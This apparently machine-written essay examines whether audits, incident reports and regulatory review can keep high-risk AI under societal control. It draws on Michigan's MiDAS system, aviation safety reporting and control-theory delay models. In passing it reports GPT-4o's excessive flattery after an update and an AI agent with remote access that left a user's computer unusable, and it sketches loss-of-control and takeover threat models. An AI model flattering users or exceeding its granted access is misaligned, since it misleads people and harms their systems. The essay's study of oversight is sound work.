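# Can audits and incident reports keep high-risk AI under societal control?

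## How audits, incident reports and regulatory review form a feedback loop

Audits, incident reports and regulatory review are the main ways societies check artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use. In an audit, someone who does not run a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. An incident report describes a harmful or dangerous event to a body that can learn from it or act on it. In regulatory review, a public authority considers audit findings and incident reports, decides whether a system meets the rules, and orders a change if it does not.

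Audits, incident reports and regulatory review can form a feedback loop, a cycle of observing a system, comparing it with a goal and acting on the difference. The idea comes from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The usual example is a thermostat, but the loop around an AI system is much longer and runs through complaints, offices and courts.

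### A faulty benefits system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to check claims for unemployment benefits, identify fraud and start recovering the money. The agency was short of funds after the 2008 recession. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). MiDAS was partly meant to correct these failures, but it overcorrected badly.

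Carr reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and that its error rate reached 93 per cent. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, however, puts the number wrongly accused at more than 34,000. The University of Michigan's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* reports about 50,000 accusations, of which a 2017 state review found more than 90 per cent to be false.

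The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes one claimant's dispute with the agency. Grant Bauserman drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency told him in one notice that he was ineligible, accused him in another of misleading it, and demanded $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The state's hearing office returned the protest to the agency without deciding it, and on 16 June 2015 the agency intercepted his tax refund. It eventually reviewed what he had submitted, declared its own findings "null and void" on 30 September, and later returned the money.

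Other claimants noticed later than he did. Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who later became the agency's director, told Michigan Public (2015) that a debt went to collection automatically if the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days. Some people first learned of the accusation when they saw money missing from their wages or tax refunds.

The Michigan Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the audit showed the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and that judges had sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of non-fraud cases. The agency generally agreed with the findings. Bauserman's class action, filed in September 2015, rested on a different standard, due process, which is the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes a person's property.

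The agency made the correction before the audit and the court rulings. In the fall of 2015, after years of public criticism, it said that employees would double-check the system's findings (FOX 17, 2016), and it stopped deciding fraud cases automatically. Compensation took longer. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a court approved it in January 2024.

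### The parts of the loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. It also describes an older scheme from management studies, in which an assessor compares the sensor's reading with a standard before anyone acts. That comparison is worth treating as a separate step because, in public life, the people who find a fact and the people who set the standard often work for different bodies.

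Sensing means gathering information about what a system is doing. In Michigan, that information came from Bauserman's protest and the growing number of appeals. Comparison means checking the information against a standard, such as due process or a tolerable error rate. Decision means choosing a response. Intervention means carrying out that response in the system itself, for instance by having an employee review the software's output before it reaches the debt collector.

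A good decision also requires a reasonably accurate model of the system being controlled, a condition Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. For example, managers who believed MiDAS was accurate could have concluded from 26,000 appeals that they needed more judges.

A 2026 essay on AI risk, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies much the same division to AI companies and those who oversee them. A company observes the AI system it runs largely through logs, so anyone who falsifies the logs disables the company's sensing. A regulator with good information may still decide badly because it has too few analysts or because lobbyists have influenced it.

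Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book on safety engineering, describes a feedback loop that failed after the sensing stage. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 started when a relief valve stuck open. Eleven such valves had stuck open at other plants in the preceding nine years, and another American plant had gone through a similar sequence of events only a year earlier. Plant operators had to report irregular events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it held an enormous amount of information, but nobody analysed it consistently until after the accident.

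### What each channel supplies

Auditors examine a system on a schedule and make a first comparison of what they find against stated criteria. Leveson would have them check whether an organisation is enforcing its safety constraints in daily operation and whether the assumptions behind the original design are still true. The weakness is the gap between audits. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) points out that audits and reviews are too complex, costly and slow to run continuously, and argues that direct feedback from users gives a timelier signal. That fits the Michigan case, where Bauserman protested more than a year before the audit was published.

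An incident report follows an event rather than a schedule, so it can arrive quickly and may describe a failure that no auditor had thought to look for. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), such reports are collected to find causes, improve accountability and reduce the risk of recurrence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a reporting system as a first step towards using data to weigh the benefits and costs of regulation. Authorities can pool the reports to warn users and inform later rules.

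However, incident reports are limited as measurements because they seldom come with a count of how often people used the system without trouble. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that, without such context, people will conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. If reports double in a year while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third.

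Regulators use audit findings and incident reports to decide whether and how to intervene, and they provide any legal force behind the intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a well-developed version of this process in air traffic control. Controllers report incidents to supervisors, who pass them to design, management, safety and legal teams, and those teams report to the regulator where necessary. The regulator considers audit findings alongside the number of incidents per flight operation, so that it does not mistake an increase in traffic for an increase in danger. New rules and procedures go back down the same chain. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

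### Feedback and feedforward

That period of simulation is feedforward control, which means acting on a prediction of an effect before it appears. A living-room thermostat works by feedback, because it starts the boiler once the room has cooled. With feedforward, a sensor on the outside wall can start the boiler when the weather turns cold, while the room is still warm. Ashby's account of regulation, as Chin and colleagues present it, is close to the outdoor sensor, in that the regulator detects a disturbance and counteracts it to keep the important variables within bounds. Feedforward can prevent a harm entirely, but only if the prediction is right, and a prediction based on outdoor temperature can be wrong if somebody has left a window open.

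In AI governance, licences and pre-release tests are feedforward controls, which act on predictions of harm. So was OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it for deception and spam. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) notes that the company named few novel uses, and that outsiders quickly adapted a smaller version to new tasks, including a tool that suggests computer code. A student also reportedly reproduced the withheld model. The effects of a general-purpose system are hard to predict when its users decide what it is for.

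Most AI law combines checks before release with monitoring afterwards. The checks are meant to prevent harm that nobody could repair later, and monitoring is meant to catch whatever they failed to predict. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market, and for monitoring and reports of serious incidents afterwards. Checks and monitoring also depend on each other, since people who design pre-release tests take many of their test cases from past failures.

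### What it means for a society to be in control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals that are not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Besides a working feedback loop, this requires being able to revise the goals, having enough different responses for the disturbances that arise (Ashby called this requisite variety), and keeping the parts of the system from working against the whole. Someone can control a system without directing every part of it, as a shepherd with a dog does with a flock. On this view, people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. They could also lose that control to AI far below the level of superintelligence.

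*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or stop the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They must also answer for failing to use that capacity. The ability to warn, audit or publish does not count as control. The paper distinguishes technical control, which concerns whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which concerns whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

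Michigan always had technical control of MiDAS, since the agency could end automatic fraud decisions and did so in 2015. Institutional control failed for almost two years. Chin and colleagues' definition focuses instead on the gap between the goal of recovering fraudulent payments and what the software did to pursue it.

The two accounts differ most over large groups. Chin and colleagues accept that goals can emerge from a crowd with nobody in charge, and describe humanity as having no defined locus of authority and no deliberately designed control loop. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a problem in any arrangement where nobody is in a position to say no. A usable definition of societal control draws on both accounts. A society controls an AI system if it can set a standard for the system, and if identifiable people or bodies can detect a departure from that standard and change or stop the system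 in time to make a difference.

### Which effects are high-risk

A high-risk effect is one that can seriously damage people's lives, health, livelihoods or rights, or the institutions they rely on. Software does not have to be advanced to have such an effect, as MiDAS shows. A feedback loop depends more on whether anyone can see the effect and undo it.

Feedback works best for effects that are visible and reversible. When an agency seizes a tax refund, for example, the victim knows about it, and the agency can send the money back.

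Diffuse effects are harder to report because they are spread over many people and no single event marks them. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. Afterwards they solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. The participants would probably not have filed an incident report, and the researchers could detect the loss only because they had a comparison group. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, find a similar contrast in writing on AI catastrophe. Some writers expect a quick and overt takeover, while others expect threats and vulnerabilities to accumulate slowly until something triggers a loss of control.

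Some effects are irreversible, such as a death, or an AI system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Feedback from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can still help if somebody reports them and the next event is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

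The same system can have both reversible and lasting effects, and a reversible effect can become hard to undo over time. The agency returned Bauserman's money within months, but Carr describes other claimants who lost homes to foreclosure or went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years after the agency had changed the system.

### Three positions

Opinions differ on whether a feedback loop of audits, incident reports and regulatory review can keep high-risk AI under societal control. One view is that it can if the checks are well designed and someone acts on the findings. A second is that feedback alone comes too late, because AI systems change and spread faster than authorities can review them and some effects cannot be reversed. A third is that the companies under scrutiny gradually come to control the checks, since they often pay the auditors, hold the information and help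 shape the rules. These views differ on whether the events that matter get reported, whether audits find what is wrong, how long correction takes, and who can order it.

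## The view that feedback can work if it is well built

People who hold this view argue that testing can't catch every failure, so society has to learn from what happens when a model is in use. A developer can examine a model for months and still miss a failure that appears only when millions of people use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) attributes this partly to complexity, drawing on normal accident theory, a school of thought about industrial disasters which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. The paper adds that a model can show new abilities after release.

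In April 2025, for example, OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts the company's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately could easily have missed the problem.

Acting too early is also risky. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench an ineffective policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm.

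The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule can become outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That made sense when training largely determined what a model could do. But developers can now also improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem repeatedly, and the threshold doesn't count the computing this takes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts. The second model could have the same ability and still be below the EU threshold by a factor of ten.

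Supporters of this view propose starting with rules that produce evidence, then tightening or replacing them as the evidence comes in. They can point to an industry that has worked this way for fifty years.

### How aviation reporting works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

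The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which had researchers who studied human error and had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

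Anyone involved in flying can file a report. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent about 250 each.

A report can spare the reporter a fine or a suspended licence, though it doesn't erase the violation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The person must also prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

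Most of the analysts are current or former pilots, controllers or mechanics. Two of them screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter to clarify something. They remove anything that could identify the reporter, return the top strip of the form as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

NASA does the sensing in this feedback loop but has no authority to correct what it finds, so it alerts the FAA, airlines or airports, which decide what to do and intervene. In 2023, an alert about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport led the airport to promise a larger painted X, closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year concerned two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA promised to correct them.

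Patterns across many reports can lead to larger changes. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight. NASA also says the system played a key part in developing crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions.

### What the reports have achieved

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, put the average for 2025 at 11,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Staffing has limited what NASA can do with the rest. In an older interview, the system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that her staff fully processed only 20 per cent of reports.

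The number of reports is a poor guide to safety, because a rise and a fall can both be read as good news. Reports to NASA's ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic, and had nearly recovered by 2023. NASA called the 2023 surge a sign of a healthy safety culture (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a separate reporting programme, found a fall in its own numbers encouraging, although it has also warned that employees may simply be reporting less.

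Accident figures are more useful. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* reports that accidents in general and commercial aviation have trended downwards over the past 20 years while flight hours have risen. The accident rate per flight hour has therefore fallen faster than the number of accidents.

Reporting's contribution to that fall is much less certain. ASRS was already almost 30 years old when the 20-year period began, so its creation can't explain the decline by itself. Aircraft, navigation and training improved over the same years, and no comparable country did everything else the same without a reporting system. NASA itself says the accidents ASRS has prevented "are unknowable". The case for ASRS rests on the hazards that were fixed after people reported them, and on Flight 514, where an existing warning didn't reach the crew.

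### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* applies similar reasoning to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and takes a "trust but verify" approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down.

The report would trust companies, which have much of the expertise, to explain how they manage risk. It recommends that they disclose more about where they get their data, how they protect and test their models, and what happens after release. Verification would come from whistleblowers, reports of adverse events, and outside evaluators with legal protection for their work. Existing regulators could act on many of the adverse event reports without new powers over AI.

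The report includes simulations, historical cases and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, as evidence alongside observed harm. This is important to the case because critics often assume that evidence-based policy must wait until someone gets hurt, which the report does not propose.

California put much of this approach into a law, SB 53, in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues describe a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The law sets no standard for the disclosures. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it requires large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*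 page, large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. The state still has to decide how much detail it wants and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

So far California has relied more on trust than on verification, and it mostly sees what developers choose to write about themselves. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws. One creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors, and the other creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

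Supporters would answer that the rules are supposed to change. The California report warns that early choices can constrain policy for years, and asks lawmakers to plan from the start to revise the thresholds that decide who is covered, and even to replace the measure if necessary. Revision has already begun. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend measures on compulsory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, and wider incident reporting. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs. A lightly prescriptive law has thus led to stricter proposals within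 about a year, although they are not binding until the state adopts them.

A harder problem is that the same information is supposed to serve both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems pursue both, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People report more freely when they don't expect a fine, but holding someone accountable may require one. Aviation separates the two goals by keeping NASA apart from the FAA. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a similar split, with a voluntary channel for learning and a separate one through which citizens' complaints could lead to audits.

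### Rules that adapt

Complexity theory offers another argument for rules that change with experience. It studies systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and ecosystems, in which a small change can have a large and unexpected effect. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think that AI and the settings where people use it behave this way. They borrow the idea of adaptive governance from climate and environmental policy. Under this approach, institutions repeatedly revise their rules in response to new information while keeping their broader goals.

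Most AI frameworks allow for updates in some way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document" and plans regular reviews. The EU can amend certain key provisions of the AI Act without rewriting all of it. But Kolt and colleagues found that the frameworks don't specify what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it added a type of system to its high-risk list.

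They don't necessarily regard this vagueness as a defect, since no rule can anticipate every contingency. Some vagueness is sensible, but it leaves the feedback loop dependent on an official deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Companies that would prefer no change can always ask for more evidence. A rule could instead set a date or a number of incidents at which the authority must reconsider it, without dictating what the authority decides.

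Kolt and colleagues also argue that gathering evidence first is not always best. When damage can cascade through connected systems, acting on partial information may work where waiting for better information would take too long. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before the disease has spread. They add that human review may be too slow for AI systems used on a large scale, so regulators may need automated oversight even though it has its own risks. On their account, adaptive governance includes acting early and being prepared to reverse the decision.

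### Institutions and resilience

Whether feedback has time to work depends on how quickly AI changes society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. For drug trials, the next step would be to ask how they could become faster without becoming less reliable.

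In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They define it as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm". Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Defenders also adopted freely available automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match.

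For biological weapons, the same approach would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker has used AI, and they don't require regulators to predict which model will be dangerous. Resilience also makes feedback more useful, because a society that can withstand a first failure has a chance to learn from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the change to AI to be smooth by default, and note that teenagers could bring down major websites during the early years of internet attacks. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, which the US government has been bad at arranging. They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about pace is therefore much stronger for drug development or employment than for deliberate misuse.

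Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on "societal resilience". That weakens the claim that resilience is neglected, at least in funding. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard against its risks. This supports the call for more resilience, but it also suggests that institutions can't be relied on to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the premise about pace altogether, expecting AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome many of the limits on which Kapoor and Narayanan rely.

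### How far the aviation comparison holds

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* proposes an AI counterpart to aviation's confidential near-miss database. A form and a neutral office would be easy enough to copy, but aviation reporting also benefited from advantages that AI has only in part: accidents that are hard to hide, fairly standard equipment, designs that change slowly, and an industry in which almost everybody wants to avoid a crash.

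Airliner crashes are obvious, so the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) didn't have to discover them, and it offers no immunity for them. It could concentrate on near misses that would otherwise have stayed private. Users can see some AI failures for themselves, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Other failures happen inside a company or look like an ordinary refusal of a loan or benefit, and the person affected may not know that AI was involved.

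Even a visible AI failure can be hard to explain. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, may need records of the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the records are sensitive. A law could narrow this gap with aviation by requiring developers to keep the records and show them to investigators, much as airlines must carry flight recorders.

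The equipment comparison is better than it first appears. Many AI products run on a few foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies adapt. A report about one product may therefore reveal a fault in many others, and a developer can sometimes repair the underlying model for all of them. But Kolt and colleagues point out that a minor defect can also spread through all those products. Companies also add their own instructions, software and tools, so two products built on the same model may still fail in different ways.

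Shared interest is weaker in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports a misleading chart may have to fly the same approach next week. An AI developer may care about safety and its reputation, but the harm often falls on others. In cases of misuse, the person with the most information may be a criminal. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million fraud carried out with the help of general-purpose AI, which the fraudsters would not have reported even if promised immunity.

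For harms of that kind, pesticide reporting may be a better model than aviation reporting. Pesticides can injure farm workers and consumers far from the farm, so American authorities draw on reports from poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies as well as from the people who handle the chemicals. An AI equivalent could take reports from banks that notice fraud or hospitals that treat someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice. The pesticide system is much more cumbersome than a single NASA form, but it doesn't depend on those responsible for the harm to report it.

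AI meets the condition of slow design change least well. Aircraft of the same type can fly for decades, so a lesson remains useful long after the first report. An AI developer can alter a model overnight, and a detailed finding about one version may not apply to the next. Lessons about how people use the technology should last longer, as crew resource management did through several generations of cockpits. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made changes that left it unusable. A later model might not make the same mistake, but the user would still be wise to give it less access.

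## The view that feedback alone comes too late

People who think feedback alone comes too late argue that every correction relies on an observation that is already old when the correction takes effect. If a harm grows or changes quickly enough in the meantime, audits, incident reports and regulatory review can fail even when everyone involved is honest and competent. For example, a lesson about an AI model loses much of its value if the developer replaces the model before anybody acts on the lesson.

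The argument draws on cybernetics and on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with problems such as keeping a ship on course or a chemical plant at a safe temperature. Its proponents conclude that somebody must also act before the evidence is complete, not that feedback is useless.

### Enough responses, often enough

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ross Ashby explains regulation as a game. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and the regulator wins if that outcome is the desired one.

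Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator can produce the desired outcome in at most three rows, because a fourth would require reusing a column. The nine disturbances will therefore lead to at least three different outcomes, and holding the outcome constant would take nine responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different possibilities. In one of his examples, a photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and exposure needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniformly good negatives.

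An AI regulator might have only fines to deal with fraud, biased decisions and faulty medical advice. Fines may deter a company, but they do nothing about a model that people have already downloaded. Ashby's law doesn't require a separate response to every failure, though. Ashby later allows one response to produce the same outcome for different disturbances. If one response works against ten disturbances, the regulator needs far fewer responses. Switching a system off is such a response. This is one reason why the power to make a developer or operator halt, withdraw or change a system, called stop authority, matters so much.

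Ashby also shows that the variety a regulator can control is limited by its capacity as a channel of communication, which is the amount of information it can take in and pass on in a given time. In one of the book's exercises, a general faces ten army divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits of information a day. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten signallers keep the general informed, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter. However wise the general is, the signallers can send only 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million that complete regulation would take.

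Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature only once a year. The house will freeze even if the boiler is powerful enough for any winter. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. By that distinction, a regulator that can withdraw a product but never does has less variety than its legal powers suggest.

An annual audit is like a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) considers how businesses should supervise AI agents. It cites an argument that occasional audits can't be the only check on agents that choose their own way through a task, because the agents can do so many different things. Under the paper's proposed test, the variety of behaviour that human supervisors can handle, multiplied by how much their tools extend it, must at least equal the variety of the agents'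 behaviour at its peak. A company that gets better at deploying agents automatically can fail this test sooner, because interactions between agents multiply faster than the capacity to oversee them.

Ashby also found that a regulator can never be perfect if it learns of disturbances only through the errors they cause, because the better it suppresses errors, the less information it receives. But perfection is often unnecessary. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and it can drink at any point. The small errors supply the information needed to prevent a large one. The same could be true of AI if serious harms first appear on a small scale and there is enough time to respond before a large one occurs.

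### Load, lag, gain and lead

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied these ideas to governments in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He noted that the word "government" comes from a Greek root for the art of steering a ship. Powell quotes Deutsch's account of what decides whether a government reaches a moving goal in *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985).

Load is how far and how fast the situation changes. A new model every two months puts a heavier load on a regulator than a new model every two years. Lag is the time between receiving information about the change and carrying out a response. Deutsch wanted to know how much of the lag came from noticing a problem, how much from reaching a decision, and how much from officials and citizens changing their habits. He also asked how much delay wider consultation adds, which is a difficult question for anyone who wants AI regulation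 to be both fast and democratic.

Gain is the amount of change each corrective step produces. Lead is how far ahead of its last observation a government can accurately predict, much as a hunter aims in front of a moving bird. Deutsch thought that more load or lag always lowers the chances of success, more lead always raises them, and more gain helps only up to a point.

Too much correction can be as bad as too little. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes a car whose cruise control can't maintain 60 uphill and makes up for it by going 80 downhill. A regulator could similarly follow a year of lax enforcement with a ban that arrives after companies have fixed the problem.

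Deutsch measures lag from when information arrives, but the delay that matters to a victim starts with the harm and includes any months before anyone reported it.

### The longest delay a growing harm allows

Suppose criminals use a new AI tool for fraud, and spend part of their takings on more fraud. Let x(t) be the amount by which the fraud exceeds what society will accept at time t. Left alone, this excess grows at a rate a, so that the increase at each moment is a times its present size. Regulators push it down in proportion to its size a time T ago, which is the latest figure they have:

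x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − T)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the excess changes, k is the strength of the correction (Deutsch's gain), and T is the delay.

Without a delay, any k greater than a works, because the correction always outweighs the growth. With a delay, k must still be greater than a, or the correction couldn't hold even a steady excess in place. But k can also be too large. When the fraud starts to fall, regulators keep correcting for the larger amount they measured earlier, so they correct too much and ease off too late, and the fraud returns.

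A rough calculation shows where the limit lies. If the excess changes smoothly, its size a time T ago was about x(t) − T x′(t), its present size minus T times its present rate of change. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives:

(1 − kT) x′(t) = −(k − a) x(t)

Since k is greater than a, the right-hand side is negative whenever there is an excess. The excess therefore shrinks only if 1 − kT is positive, so k must be less than 1/T. A value of k between a and 1/T exists only if aT is less than 1. An exact analysis, which allows for oscillations, leaves somewhat more room for k but gives the same limit on the delay.

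A harm growing at rate a multiplies by about 2.7 in a time of 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times. Regulators who respond only to the last measured size must act within that time. The longest delay is about 5.2 months if the harm doubles every 3.6 months, and about 17 months if it doubles every 12 months. These figures are illustrative. The evaluation group METR has estimated that AI capability on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, but this doesn't mean that harm doubles as quickly.

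A real regulator's delay would need to be well below the limit, because the room for error disappears as the delay approaches it. For the 3.6-month doubling time, the exact analysis shows that a regulator with a one-month delay would have to remove between 19 and 145 per cent of the last measured excess each month. With a five-month delay, the range narrows to between 19.3 and 20.4 per cent, and no public authority can set the strength of its enforcement that precisely.

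There are two good objections to applying this equation to AI. The first is that many harms don't grow exponentially. A benefits system that wrongly accuses the same number of people every month does steady damage, and a scam eventually runs out of people to deceive. The second is that some problems shrink without intervention. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018), a control theory paper, notes that a system that is already stable can tolerate any delay, because a controller that does nothing will keep it stable. For harms like these, a late correction allows more damage but is still possible. The equation applies best to harms that feed their own growth, such as malicious software that copies itself, and only until they start to run out of targets.

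The other objection is that a society isn't a single quantity with a single delay. The equation assumes that doubling the harm doubles the correction, and that doubling the correction doubles its effect. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) agrees with Kolt and colleagues that AI is part of a complex system, and adds that even an elaborate rule can have little effect. This argument casts doubt on any exact figure for the longest delay, but it isn't reassuring, because Paz also expects the harm to be delayed and amplified by feedback.

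Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, modelled a democracy whose institutions respond late to voters, while the voters respond to the state of the democracy. With a single delay of four years, the model became unstable when voters' sensitivity to departures from the norm passed 11.4 on his scale. When he spread the delays evenly between zero and eight years, keeping the average the same, the limit rose to 13.7. With many short delays and a few very long ones, it rose to 24.1. In this model, fast responses can therefore make up for long delays elsewhere.

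Gros also found that recovery becomes slow even below the limit. At a sensitivity of about 7.5, well inside the stable range for a single delay, his model democracy took about three decades to recover from a shock. Anyone watching it for ten years could easily have concluded that it wasn't recovering.

### What prediction can do

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to regulators who respond only to the size of a harm. Regulators who also respond to how fast it is growing can tolerate a longer delay. American Scientist explains that engineers add this kind of feedback because it opposes rapid changes and damps oscillations. In the fraud example, where the harm doubles every 3.6 months, it could raise the longest tolerable delay to just under twice the earlier limit, or about 10 months. But regulators would need reliable figures for the rate of growth, which incident reports alone can't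 supply.

If a regulator knows how fast the harm grows, how long the delay is and what effect its earlier corrections have, it can estimate the harm's present size from an old reading and respond to that estimate. In principle this works with a delay of any fixed length, and it is what Deutsch meant by "lead".

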